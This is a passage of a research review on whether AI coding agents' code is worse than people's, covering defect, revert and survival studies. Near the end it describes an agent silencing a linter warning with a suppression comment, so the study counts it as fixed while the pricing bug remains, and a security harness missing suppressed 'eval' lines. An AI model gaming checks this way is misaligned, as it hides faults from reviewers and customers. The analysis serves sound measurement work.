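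He and colleagues tried to settle it with a placebo test, which looks at an outcome that the suspected cause shouldn't affect. If that outcome changes as much as the outcome of interest, something else is probably responsible for both changes.

For each PR merged after the announcement, the researchers checked whether its author opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days. They compared AI-labelled PRs with other PRs by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-labelled ones were 5.3 percentage points more likely to be followed by a fix.

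Developers may simply do more of everything in weeks when they use AI, which would lead to more fixes even if the code were no worse. He and colleagues therefore repeated the test with new features as the placebo, since a bug in last week's PR is no reason to build a new feature. AI-labelled PRs were also 4.8 points more likely to be followed by a new feature. After allowing for this general increase, they put the excess of fixes at 0.3 points (p = 0.78), and at 0.6 points for fixes within 14 days (p = 0.63), neither significantly different from zero.

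The test is good evidence against the idea that AI code caused a wave of repairs, but it is too coarse to detect a modest increase. A fix followed 45.5% of PRs within a week, because people who open 40 PRs a month frequently make fixes. The researchers couldn't see which files each fix changed, so they would count a repair to the login page as a fix for a page counter merged three days earlier. They also looked only for fixes by the same author, so they would have missed a repair by a colleague.

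The placebo test's estimate of 0.3 points, with a p-value of 0.78, implies a 95% confidence interval from about −1.8 to +2.4 points. In the AIDev projects that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied, agents' merges needed a verified fix 1.3 points more often than human merges. The placebo test could easily have missed a difference of that size, so the two results don't contradict each other.

He and colleagues draw a similarly limited conclusion. They see evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they had no data on outages or customer complaints and couldn't measure how hard the new code will be to maintain. The changes the firm labeled as AI may also tend to be safer ones. The firm was an unusually good place to use AI, with no limit on spending and many new repositories, so other companies may get worse results.

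### Is the code harder to change later?

Code can work correctly and still be hard to change, and none of the four field studies directly tests how easy agent-written code is to change. The best evidence comes from a randomized trial, though its participants used AI assistants, not agents. *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (2024) set out the trial's plan in advance, so the researchers couldn't choose their main question after seeing the results.

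*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, some of them added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant such as GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. In the second phase, new participants each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. If the assistants had made the code more confusing, the second group should have taken longer to extend it or produced worse code.

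The researchers found no significant difference in the next developers' completion times or in CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls as a file accumulates code smells. A second statistical analysis suggested that any benefit from AI was small at most and very uncertain. Code from people who used AI regularly may have led to slightly higher CodeHealth scores. In the first phase, the median completion time was about 31% shorter for people who used AI, with no obvious disadvantage for the next developer.

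Borg works for CodeScene, which sells the CodeHealth score, but completion time doesn't depend on that product. A bigger limitation is that the trial took place in late 2024 with an assistant whose suggestions the participants could keep or reject, whereas an agent may write a whole change before anyone looks at it. The trial also used only one task in one application, and it wouldn't show problems that build up over years.

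There seems to be no comparable trial in which people extend code written by agents. In the closest experiment, agents both write and extend the code, and the results count against the view that agent code is no worse. For *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) took real projects from four collections of programming tasks. They deleted the contents of certain functions, leaving only the names and inputs, and asked an agent to rewrite them. They kept a version only if it passed the tests for the original behavior. An agent then attempted a further task, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, once with the agent's version and once with the human original.

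For the shop, this would mean having an agent rewrite a working page counter, then asking for a menu that lets customers choose how many products to see. Both versions of the counter would pass the current tests, so the difference to measure would be how easy the menu is to add to each.

The human version usually did. Patel and colleagues tested four models on each of the four collections, and in 12 of the 16 combinations the agents completed fewer tasks when they built on agent code. They completed more in three and the same number in one. These are the results for the largest collection, which has about 260 tasks from complex projects that all four models could be compared on:

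| Model | Tasks completed on human code | Tasks completed on agent code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 39.8% |
| GLM 4.7 | 45.2% | 32.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.6% | 36.7% |

The other collections were much smaller. GPT-5 did 12.5 percentage points worse on agent code in one of them, but with only 16 comparable tasks, that is a difference of two tasks. The researchers ran each combination only once, and an agent that fails a task on one attempt may complete it on the next.

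The design may also favor the human code. Each further task comes from the project's real history, so people wrote the task, its tests and its solution with the human version in place. An agent's version could be just as good and still fit the next task less well. The models may also have seen the human version in training.

Still, the results are a reason for caution about the trial by Borg and colleagues, especially because the usual complexity measures explained little about why agents completed a task on human code but failed it on agent code. The clearest signs of these failures were small differences in how the agent's version checked inputs and handled errors. The tests for the first task had not detected these differences, and static measures such as CodeHealth might not detect them either.

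## The view that volume matters more than the rate

Comparing defect rates per pull request between agents and people leaves out how many pull requests there are. If a team merges twice as many, each as likely as before to contain a fault, its software gains twice as many latent defects, which somebody has to find and repair. On this view, a small difference in defect rate between agents and people matters less than how much more code a team produces with agents.

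An illustrative sum can combine the verified-fix rates from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues (2.34% of human merges and 3.68% of agent merges, up to the end of May 2025) with the 2.09-fold rise in PRs per developer at the business-software firm by April 2026:

| PRs merged | Share that need a fix | Fixes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.34% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 3.68% | 3.7 |
| 209 | 2.34% | 4.9 |
| 209 | 3.68% | 7.7 |

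The extra output multiplies the number of fixes by 2.09, and the higher rate multiplies it by 1.57. To keep the total at 2.3 fixes, only about 1.1% of the 209 PRs could need one, which means agents' PRs would have to need fixes less than half as often as people's. The rates and the growth in output come from different projects and years, so this calculation isn't a forecast.

It also assumes that PRs stay the same size. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros et al., 2026) sampled about 112,000 PRs from June to August 2025. The median Claude Code PR changed 376 lines and the median human PR about 60, although Codex PRs tended to be small. Where agents' PRs are larger, counting PRs understates how much code they add.

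Larger PRs attract more repairs. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026) compares merged agent PRs in AIDev that updated a project's documentation with those that changed only code. The PRs that updated documentation had more later fixes to the same files within 30 days (an average of 3.8, compared with 2.1), mainly because they changed more files (an average of 25, compared with 6). Later fixes touched a slightly smaller share of their code files, 14.1% compared with 15.3%.

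Twice the defects may be acceptable in return for twice the features, but they become a problem when the number of people who can find and repair faults stays the same. In a steady state, the number of unrepaired faults in a program is the number that arrive each month multiplied by the average number of months each one lasts. If five faults arrive each month and last four months on average, the program has 20 at any time. If ten arrive each month, it has 40, unless the team reduces the average to two months.

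Practitioners often argue that the volume of AI-generated code matters more than its defect rate. Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?*, reviewed 104 publications on technical debt from AI-assisted programming and used the term "fast-integration debt" for debt that builds up when teams put speed ahead of quality. But 73 of the 104 were blogs, forum posts, industry reports and similar sources, so the review is better evidence that people worry about this debt than that the debt exists.

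### How much code AI writes

Xia and Miller (2026) collected companies' own figures in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*. Google attributes 75% of its new code to AI, and Microsoft attributes close to 30% of its codebase to AI. Meta aims for agents to handle half of its development by late 2026. In a survey of more than 200 technology decision-makers, 67% claimed that agents write over half of their organization's code each week.

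These figures are all self-reported, and Xia and Miller quote them second-hand. A company can count every autocomplete suggestion that a programmer accepts, or only whole changes by agents, so the percentages aren't comparable. They do suggest rapid growth. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) cites a news report that Google's chief executive put the AI-generated share of the company's new code at just over a quarter in October 2024.

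A high share of AI-written code doesn't necessarily mean more code. If AI wrote 75% of a company's code but total output stayed the same, the volume argument wouldn't apply. The business-software firm's records are more informative because they include both the rise in output and the AI share, which reached about 90%.

Liu and colleagues give an extreme example of volume, a compiler that Anthropic published to demonstrate its Claude model. Claude made 3,957 commits and added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks. People are unlikely to have reviewed all of that code thoroughly.

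### What AI-labelled commits leave behind

To measure how many issues such code adds across many projects, Liu and colleagues searched GitHub for commits that named an AI tool as author or co-author. They kept projects with at least 100 stars and analyzed non-test code in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. This gave them 302,579 commits, mostly by Claude and GitHub Copilot, in 6,299 repositories. Nearly half the commits were less than three months old when the researchers checked in 2026 what had become of them, so the code is much newer than AIDev's.

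The researchers ran three static-analysis tools on each changed file before and after the commit. Suppose the file that holds `order_total` already has two warnings, and Claude adds a catch-all handler near the top. The tools now report three warnings, and the two old ones have moved down a few lines. The method matches warnings between the two versions by rule, message and approximate position, which leaves the new one unmatched. That warning counts as introduced by Claude only if it is on a line that the commit changed. A warning that disappears counts as fixed, even if the commit only suppressed it.

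| Kind of issue | Introduced | Share of all issues | Commits that introduced any | Issues per affected commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 | 16.8 |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 | 17.5 |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 | 4.4 |
| All | 484,366 | 100% | 27,677 | 17.5 |

All the issues came from 9.1% of the commits, which averaged 17.5 issues each. A team that could identify the worst tenth of its changes would therefore find nearly all the issues that these tools detect, whereas the volume argument is often made as if every change carried the same small risk.

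The number of issues also overstates the number of separate mistakes. Of the 28,931 correctness issues, 23,856 were uses of a name that the code never defines. If an agent forgets one definition, the tool can report every line that uses the name. Only about one commit in 180 introduced a correctness issue.

Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 99 issues by hand and judged 85.9% to be real. At that rate, about 416,000 of the 484,366 issues would be real, though with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 91%. The sample would have contained only about six correctness issues, too few to show how reliable that category is.

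### Two examples, and how long the issues last

One of the code smells was in ArchiveBox, a program that saves copies of web pages. Claude Code rewrote the part that loads a page's saved details and wrapped it in a handler that catches every error and does nothing. If the file holding those details is damaged, ArchiveBox continues without them and shows no error, just as the shop continued without the lamp's price. Broad handlers like this accounted for 41,374 of the code smells.

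A commit removed the ArchiveBox handler within hours, in response to comments from an automated reviewer. Liu and colleagues searched every branch of each project, including unfinished work, so some of their 484,366 issues probably never reached a project's main code.

The other example is a real bug in Firecrawl, a tool that collects the content of websites. Devin added a line that passes on a value called `cache`, but nothing in that part of the program defines it. The commit was supposed to undo accidental changes to the same setting. Python stops with an error only when somebody runs the line. The maintainer removed the undefined value 42 days later.

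Anyone who used that Firecrawl function in those 42 days would have hit the error, so this is close to a production incident, a failure that affects a program's users. Liu and colleagues traced the bug and its repair through the project's history, but they don't report whether any users ran into it. They also describe a crash in Intel's depth-camera software, librealsense. Copilot had replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined, and the fix took more than three weeks. But that code was a performance test, so the crash affected the project's testing, not the cameras. An outage report from the people who ran the affected service would be better evidence of harm than either case.

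AI-labelled commits also fixed 439,817 existing code smells, slightly more than they introduced. But they introduced more correctness and security issues than they fixed, adding about 1.5 security issues for each one they removed. Agents seem better at tidying code than at finding faults that depend on how the program works, although they may have only silenced some of the smells counted as fixed.

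Of the 464,900 issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the project. That figure is also an estimate, because about 15% of the verdicts in the hand-checked sample were wrong. If somebody deleted or completely rewrote a file, its issues counted as gone.

Grouping the commits by age separates volume from rate. The table gives the researchers' counts, with the figures per commit calculated from them:

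| Age of the commit | Commits | Issues introduced per commit | Issues still present | Remaining issues per 100 commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 9 months | 17,612 | 1.22 | 22.8% | 28 |
| 6 to 9 months | 56,955 | 1.57 | 19.4% | 30 |
| 3 to 6 months | 79,986 | 1.39 | 28.2% | 39 |
| Less than 3 months | 147,979 | 1.64 | 21.3% | 35 |

The newest group has more than eight times as many commits as the oldest, but only about 25% more remaining issues per commit. The total number of remaining issues grew from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026, mostly because there were more commits. This is the clearest evidence in the data that volume matters more than the rate.

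The groups in which the largest share of issues survive aren't the oldest, so issues don't seem to disappear steadily with age. Projects apparently remove most of them within weeks and leave the rest for months. One possible security problem, a web request with no time limit that Devin added in December 2024, was still there when the researchers checked.

None of this shows that AI-written code leaves more issues than human code, or that its issues last longer, because Liu and colleagues had no human commits for comparison. Issues in human code can last a long time too. The growing total also doesn't show that the projects got worse overall, since many of the AI-labelled commits may have replaced commits that people would otherwise have written.

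### What happened when projects adopted Cursor

Comparing whole projects avoids that last difficulty because it counts all the code, whoever wrote it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed 806 open-source repositories that started using Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. (Other papers cite 807, from an earlier version.) It dated each adoption by the first commit of a Cursor settings file and matched the projects with 1,380 similar ones that hadn't adopted Cursor.

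They then used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much the two groups changed. Suppose warnings rise from 100 to 150 in projects that adopt Cursor and from 100 to 115 in similar projects that don't. The second group shows what would probably have happened without Cursor, so the estimated effect of Cursor is an increase of about 30% (150 divided by 115).

| Monthly measure | Average change after adopting Cursor |
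|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6%, not clearly different from zero |
| Lines added | +28.6% |
| Static-analysis warnings in the project | +30.3% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0%, not clearly different from zero |
| Code complexity | +41.6% |

The increase in lines added was brief, which the average doesn't show. In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as they would have otherwise, but the gain was gone after two months. The extra warnings and complexity remained, and a further analysis suggests that they then slowed development, which would help explain why the gain didn't last.

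These results partly support the volume argument. He and colleagues found that growth in code volume was a major cause of the extra warnings. But the estimates in the table already adjust for the size of each codebase, so it is hard to tell how much of the 30% comes from more code and how much from worse code. Complexity increased even after the researchers accounted for how fast a project was growing, so the kind of code mattered as well as the amount.

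The Cursor projects lost their output gains within months, which also weakens the illustrative calculation, because it assumes that output stays at 2.09 times its old level. The business-software firm was still producing at that level in April 2026. It may have had newer tools, or its hundreds of paid developers may have been able to keep up with its code, whereas half the Cursor projects had three contributors or fewer.

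The settings file shows only that somebody in the project tried Cursor, not how much anyone used it. Cursor didn't make its agent mode the default until February 2025, so many of these projects started with a less independent tool. Some of the projects in the comparison group probably used other AI tools, in which case the figures measure the effect of adding Cursor to the tools developers already used.

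### How long agents' code lasts

Defects build up only if the code containing them stays in use. GitClear, a company that analyzes code repositories, reported that the share of lines changed or reverted within two weeks of being written rose as AI assistants spread. If agents' code is mostly temporary, its defects may disappear with it, though the team will have to do the work again.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested this idea on 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged PRs in 215 AIDev projects. The researchers followed each line from the merge to the end of 2025 and recorded when a later commit first changed or deleted it. Their main result is a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly later commits change or delete agents' lines and human lines in the same project. A ratio of 1 means the same pace, and a ratio below 1 means that agents' lines last longer.

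The ratio was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 0.93. By the end of 2025, later commits had changed 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human-written lines, so the agents' code was not disposable. The groups did not differ in the first two weeks, and the gap appeared later.

These figures weight every PR equally, regardless of length. When Rahman and colleagues weighted every line equally instead, a few enormous PRs dominated the result, and the ratio of 0.91 was no longer clearly different from 1. Among the agents, lines by Codex and Copilot lasted longer than human lines, while Devin's lasted about as long.

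Popescu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion over shorter periods of three days to three weeks. All the lines added in a commit were more likely to survive if the commit was human than if it came from any of the agents. But agents did more of their work in small personal projects. About 75% of the Codex PRs in the sample were in repositories with no stars, compared with 40.5% of the human PRs. New personal projects probably change quickly whoever writes the code, so the projects may explain some of the difference.

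In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab ran their analysis in 88 ways to test how much the result depended on their choice of method. Code from Copilot and the other agents that developers supervise closely lasted at least as long as human code in nearly every version. For Devin, the result changed with the method, and comparisons within the same project showed no clear difference from human code.

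The most important finding for the volume argument is that roughly 70% of the agents' lines were still unchanged after at least five months, so any hidden defects in them had probably stayed too. But long survival alone doesn't show that the code is good.

### Why developers change agents' code

The reasons for later changes are more informative. *Will It Survive?* found that bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' lines and 32.5% of those that changed human lines, a difference that could be due to chance. Xia and Miller found a larger gap in newer code, from 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Later commits changed agents' lines about as often as human lines overall, but agents' lines had a 46% higher rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes, security fixes and reverts. Rahman and colleagues applied a similar design to AIDev, and their result for corrective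 changes depended on how they classified the commits.

Xia and Miller also tested something close to the volume argument. When agents wrote a larger share of a project's code one month, the rate of corrective work tended to be higher the next month, including work done by people. This would follow from the argument if developers can't absorb the extra code. But this is only an association. A team preparing a major release might use agents heavily to finish its features and then spend the next month fixing bugs, regardless of who wrote them.

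The extra work varied by project. The maintenance burden of a project's agent-written code was on average about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of changes merged without review. Volume may therefore do more damage when it leads a team to review less.

### If agents also make repairs cheaper

The volume argument is much weaker if agents speed up repairs as much as they speed up new code. They already do a lot of the repair work. In the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, the agent that had written the original change also wrote 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' merges. Liu and colleagues describe a project in which Copilot wrote a command in a way that could have let an attacker run their own commands. A developer later removed the risk with Copilot's help. At the business-software firm, bug fixes grew even faster than total output.

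But an agent can shorten only the time between somebody noticing a fault and repairing it. Suppose a fault lasts 90 days and nobody knows about it for the first 85. If agents cut the remaining five days to almost nothing, the program contains about 6% fewer faults at any time. If the team also produces twice as much code at the same defect rate, the number of faults instead rises by 89%. The Firecrawl bug fits this pattern, since it lasted 42 days although deleting one undefined value takes a minute.

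In their second study, Rahman and colleagues also found that human developers still made most of the later changes to agents' code, by every measure they used. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* reports that humans made about 83% of the changes to files that agents had created. These figures include all kinds of changes, so they don't contradict the 69.6%, which covers only verified fixes within 30 days.

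Easy repairs don't help much if nobody asks an agent to make them. Agents can update documentation easily, yet De Michele and Tantithamthavorn found that when an agent PR changed a code file without updating any documentation, a later PR changed the file and updated documentation within 90 days in only 24% of cases. The figure was 48% for files whose first change included documentation. Some of the gap reflects differences between projects, but a gap remained when the researchers compared files within the same project.

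Agents' repairs can also introduce new faults, as Devin's did in Firecrawl. This adds little to the total if repairs are as reliable as other changes. At a rate of 3.68%, the 7.7 fixes in the illustrative sum would become 8.0. How long faults go unnoticed matters far more. A team could shorten that time by having agents search old code for faults instead of waiting for users to report them.

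## Why studies of the same pull requests disagree

Two studies of AIDev's pull requests disagree. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents' merged pull requests needed verified follow-up fixes more often than people's, with an odds ratio of 1.62. Kraishan found that agents' work was not generally reverted more often, and the five agents combined had fewer reverts than people did. Fixes and reverts are different events, so both results can be correct. But if agents' code were simply worse or better than people's, the two measures should normally agree.

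The two studies disagree partly because they examined mostly different PRs. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared 2,012 merged agent PRs with human ones, all from projects with at least 500 stars and from before June 2025. Kraishan followed 23,248 merged agent PRs from projects with more than 100 stars, up to the end of July. The smaller set could make up at most 9% of the larger one.

The projects also differ in how often agent PRs are reviewed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that, in AIDev's curated subset, 71% of agent PRs in projects that also had human PRs in the dataset received a review from a person or a bot, compared with about 26% of agent PRs in other projects. More than half of the agent merges in Kraishan's comparison came from projects without human PRs in the dataset. These projects may record fewer reverts for the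 same number of faults, which would make agents look better than they are.

### Larger changes contain more issues

A count of issues per PR makes whoever writes longer PRs look worse. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, show how large this effect can be. They took 1,210 merged bug-fix PRs by agents from 206 Python projects in AIDev. For each one, they ran the static-analysis tool SonarQube on the project just before and just after the merge, and counted the new issues:

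| Agent | PRs | PRs with a new issue | New issues | Average per PR | Most in one PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 949 | 13.2% | 456 | 0.5 | 30 |
| GitHub Copilot | 106 | 20.8% | 235 | 2.2 | 94 |
| Devin | 100 | 26.0% | 99 | 1.0 | 22 |
| Cursor | 40 | 22.5% | 331 | 8.3 | 233 |
| Claude Code | 15 | 53.3% | 69 | 4.6 | 35 |

On average, Cursor's PRs had about 17 times as many new issues as Codex's. But one PR accounts for 233 of Cursor's 331 issues, and without it the average would fall from 8.3 to 2.5. When the researchers divided the issues by the number of changed lines, the differences between agents were no longer statistically significant, although Cursor's median was still the highest.

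That second result is weaker than it sounds. For every agent except Claude Code, more than half of the PRs had no new issues, so those four agents would each have a median density of zero if all their PRs were counted. Cursor's median was above zero, so the comparison seems to cover only PRs with at least one issue. There were 190 of these, including nine by Cursor and eight by Claude Code, and a test on groups as small as those two can easily miss a large difference.

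The study also has no human group, so it can't show whether agents' fixes are worse than people's. About 89% of the issues were code smells and 4% were bugs. The most common bug was a call with the wrong number of arguments, such as `page_count(95)` without the number of items per page. Python stops with an error when it reaches such a line. Claude Code's 15 PRs contained 16 of the 23 cases.

Dividing by changed lines can also overcorrect. If an agent adds 400 lines of routine code along with one serious fault, the defect rate per line stays low despite the fault. Kraishan's search for reverts favors large PRs in another way, because it checks only the file that each PR changed most. If a PR changed ten files, the search misses a revert that touched only the other nine.

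PR size probably explains little of the disagreement between the two AIDev studies. The median human PR in Kraishan's sample changed 52 lines, and the medians for Codex, Devin, Copilot and Cursor were between 61 and 96. Claude Code's median was 495, but it wrote only about 1% of the agent PRs.

### People choose which tasks agents get

Kraishan suggests that agents did well partly because people gave them bounded, well-specified tasks. A developer might give an agent a clearly described bug and keep a difficult redesign, for example. Easy tasks would make agents look better on every measure, and Kraishan points out that the data can't separate this effect from the quality of the agents' code.

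The bias can also make agents look worse. Codex mostly built new features, which may need more corrections than small changes to finished code. Khosravani and Mockus found that people used agents to fix bugs more often than they fixed bugs themselves, and bug fixes tend to be in code that has already caused trouble.

One remedy is to compare agents and people on the same kind of task. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) does this for infrastructure code, the files that describe which servers, databases and permissions a project needs so that a tool can set them up automatically. Among PRs that created new infrastructure, 39.4% of those by agents and 39.8% of those by people introduced a maintenance problem the study looked for. The most common was the lack of a shared record of what the tool had already set up. These nearly equal rates cover only a narrow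 set of problems in a specialized kind of code, and two tasks of the same kind can still differ in difficulty.

### Agent PRs in the human group

AIDev's human group contains some PRs that people didn't write. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 of its 6,618 PRs, or 16%, after checking by hand that bots or AI agents had created them. Some of those bots may not have been coding agents. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) found disclosures of an agent's help in at least 5% of the human group's PRs. Neither figure includes PRs whose authors used an agent and left no trace of it.

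Mislabelled PRs make the two groups look more alike. If 16% of the human merges studied by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues were really by agents and needed fixes at the agents' rate of 3.68%, the true human rate would be about 2.1% instead of 2.34%, and the raw odds ratio would rise from 1.59 to about 1.8. The same correction to Kraishan's data would raise the human revert rate from 11.5% to about 12.2%, which would increase the agents' advantage. Such labelling errors therefore make both gaps look smaller, but they can't explain why agents do worse than humans in one study and better in the other.

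This calculation assumes that unlabelled agent PRs are like labelled ones, which may not be true. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* separates out "silent" PRs, in which nobody disclosed the agent's role. Within the same repositories, maintainers merged silent PRs about as often as human ones for most kinds of change, but merged disclosed agent PRs 6 to 12 percentage points less often. The kind of change didn't explain the difference. Developers who don't mention the agent may edit its code more thoroughly, or maintainers may be stricter when they see the label.

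Silent agents submitted 2,012 of the rejected PRs in that study and disclosed agents submitted 990, so silent PRs aren't rare. If silent PRs contain better code, studies of labelled PRs make agents look worse than they are in general use.

Liu and colleagues left out human commits for this reason. They argue that a reliable human-only group is difficult to build, and that comparing agents with an unreliable one could bias the results.

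### Who writes the follow-up fixes

Agents and people may also differ in how they correct a fault, which would change the number of follow-up fixes even if both made the same mistakes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues recorded who opened each verified fix:

| Author of the merged PR | Fixes by the same agent | Fixes by a person | Fixes by another agent or bot | All verified fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
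| OpenAI Codex | 74 | 48 | 3 | 125 |
| Devin | 64 | 21 | 3 | 88 |
| GitHub Copilot | 38 | 2 | 0 | 40 |
| Cursor | 7 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All agents | 183 | 72 | 8 | 263 |
| People | Not applicable | 98 | 12 | 110 |

Of the 263 fixes to agents' merged code, 183 (69.6%) came from the same product that wrote the code. If a developer notices a fault in Codex's code and asks Codex to correct it, the fix counts as Codex's, so the 69.6% doesn't show that agents notice their own mistakes. Teams that use one agent for most of their work would produce a high figure regardless of who notices the mistakes.

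Agents wrote most of the code in the fixes they opened, and people added commits to these fixes less often than to agents' merged PRs in general. Excluding Codex, which rarely signs its commits, agents wrote every commit in 76.4% of their fix PRs, compared with 54.1% of their merged PRs overall.

Splitting work into more PRs could bias the fix rate in either direction. If an agent delivers a feature as five small PRs and one has a fault, one merge in five needs a fix. If a person delivers the same feature with the same fault in one PR, the rate is one in one, so splitting the original work makes agents look better. The odds ratio doesn't change if the repair is split, because each merged PR is counted once, however many fixes follow.

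Agents look worse if people merge their PRs sooner and correct them afterwards. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) found in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* that 77.5% of merged agent PRs were merged by the account that opened them, compared with 57.6% of merged human PRs. With Codex, that account usually belongs to the developer who gave the agent the task. Human PRs more often needed a second person to merge them, and that person could ask for a correction first. The same correction to an agent's PR might come a day later as a separate fix.

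The data only weakly support this explanation. Agent PRs that later needed a fix had spent slightly less time under review than the others. But when Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared PRs within the same repository, review time no longer made a clear difference.

A third possible explanation is that teams repair agents' faults sooner, so more of the repairs fall within the study's 30 days. This is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. If it were, fixes to agents' code should be concentrated in the first few days, but about half of the fixes in each group came within a week. The gap also remained at day 30, when an estimated 4.5% of agent merges and 2.6% of human merges had needed a fix, although the share for human merges might catch up later.

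The explanation that best fits both studies is that teams make repairs instead of reverting when the repairs take little effort, as may have happened at the business-software firm. Teams would then record more fixes and fewer reverts, even if agents and people wrote equally faulty code. To test this, researchers would have to check the same merges for both later fixes and later reverts, and count the merges that needed either.

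### The agents differ from one another

Averages for "agents" combine products that differ more from one another than the group as a whole differs from people. In Kraishan's study, individual agents' revert rates range from 6.1% to 14.5%, a spread of 8.4 percentage points, while the combined agent rate is 3.8 points below the human rate.

The ranking of the agents also changes with the measure:

| Agent | Merges with a verified fix within 30 days | Merges reverted within 90 days | Issues introduced per commit |
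|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 5.5% | 6.1% | Not studied |
| Cursor | 5.2% | 11.4% | 1.59 |
| Devin | 3.7% | 14.5% | 0.89 |
| GitHub Copilot | 3.5% | 12.5% | 1.30 |
| Claude Code | 3.2% | 10.5% | 1.95 |

The first column comes from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, the second from Kraishan, and the third from Liu and colleagues, whose Claude figure covers all versions. Codex had the most fixes and the fewest reverts. Devin had the most reverts but introduced the fewest static-analysis issues. Claude Code had the fewest fixes and the most issues, though its fix rate is based on just two of 63 merges.

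Codex's rates fit the idea that fixes replace reverts, but its fix rate is only about two percentage points higher than Devin's, while its revert rate is more than eight points lower. Part of the difference in reverts must have another cause. Kraishan's count probably includes many reverts of unrelated changes, and the columns also cover different projects and periods.

Codex is missing from the third column because Liu and colleagues identified AI commits by the traces that tools leave in them. According to Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, fewer than 2% of Codex's commits carry such a trace. A study of commits identified this way therefore mostly measures Claude and Copilot, while a study of AIDev's PRs mostly measures Codex.

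### The code is old, and some of it had longer to fail

AIDev's newest PRs were more than 14 months old in October 2026, so nobody can tell from them whether newer agents would do better or worse than people. Better models should make fewer mistakes on a given task, but developers may respond by giving them harder tasks and checking the results less.

The newer data don't show a clear trend. The newest commits Liu and colleagues analyzed introduced about 35% more issues each than the oldest, but the share of reverts at the business-software firm had not risen by April 2026.

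Dates can also bias a comparison within one dataset. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* measured how quickly maintainers dealt with AIDev PRs. Its median agent PR dated from June 11, 2025, and its median human PR from June 24, so maintainers had 50 days to decide on the agents' PRs and 36 to decide on the human ones. If a study counted bug fixes up to a single end date, the agents' code would have two extra weeks to fail, and agents would look worse. Kraishan avoided this by following every merge for the same number of days, as did Takerngsaksiri and colleagues.

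### Silenced warnings disappear from the count

Studies based on static analysis can also miss silenced warnings, because linters normally leave out any warning covered by a suppression comment. A study that compares the code before and after a change can even count a silenced warning as fixed.

Take the handler that gave away the lamp. In the first commit, an agent adds it to the function that calculates the order total:

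```python
        try:
            total += item.price
        except Exception:
            continue
```

Pylint warns that `except Exception` is too broad. In the second commit, an agent adds a comment and leaves everything else alone:

```python
        except Exception:  # pylint: disable=broad-exception-caught
```

Here is how the before-and-after method used by Liu and colleagues would record the two commits if Pylint ran with its normal settings:

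| | First commit | Second commit |
|---|---|---|
| Pylint warnings before | 0 | 1 |
| Pylint warnings after | 1 | 0 |
| What the study records | One issue introduced | One issue fixed |
| What the customer pays for 95 worth of goods | 50 | 50 |

The agent appears to have fixed its own mistake, but the shop still loses 45 on every such order. If the agent had added the handler and the comment in the same commit, the study would have recorded nothing. If a person had written the handler and an agent had added the comment, the study would have credited the agent with fixing a human mistake.

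A comment at the top of a file has a larger effect. Suppose a file contains 12 broad handlers and an agent adds one line that switches off the warning for the whole file. All 12 warnings disappear, and the method counts them as fixed. If somebody later deletes that line, the 12 warnings return, but the method doesn't count them as new issues because it only counts warnings on lines that the commit changed.

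Some tools let researchers override comments that suppress warnings. Semgrep, which Liu and colleagues used for security issues, skips lines marked `# nosemgrep` unless the user adds the option `--disable-nosem`. ESLint, their linter for JavaScript and TypeScript, has a similar option, `--no-inline-config`. Pylint lists the warnings that comments have suppressed only if the user asks for them. SonarQube, which Cynthia and colleagues used, skips lines marked `NOSONAR`.

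Neither paper says that the researchers disabled or counted suppressions, so the default settings probably applied. Cynthia and colleagues used the same SonarQube configuration before and after each merge, which should keep a project's loosened linter settings from affecting the count but doesn't address suppression comments in the code.

Some security tools have the same gap. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) examines programs that use AI to search code for vulnerabilities. One of them, Cisco's ai-deep-sast, runs Semgrep without the option. It reports the line `return eval(data)`, which can let an attacker run their own code, but not the same line followed by `# nosemgrep`. Its reports don't show that anything was suppressed. Another program, raptor, uses the option and reports both lines.

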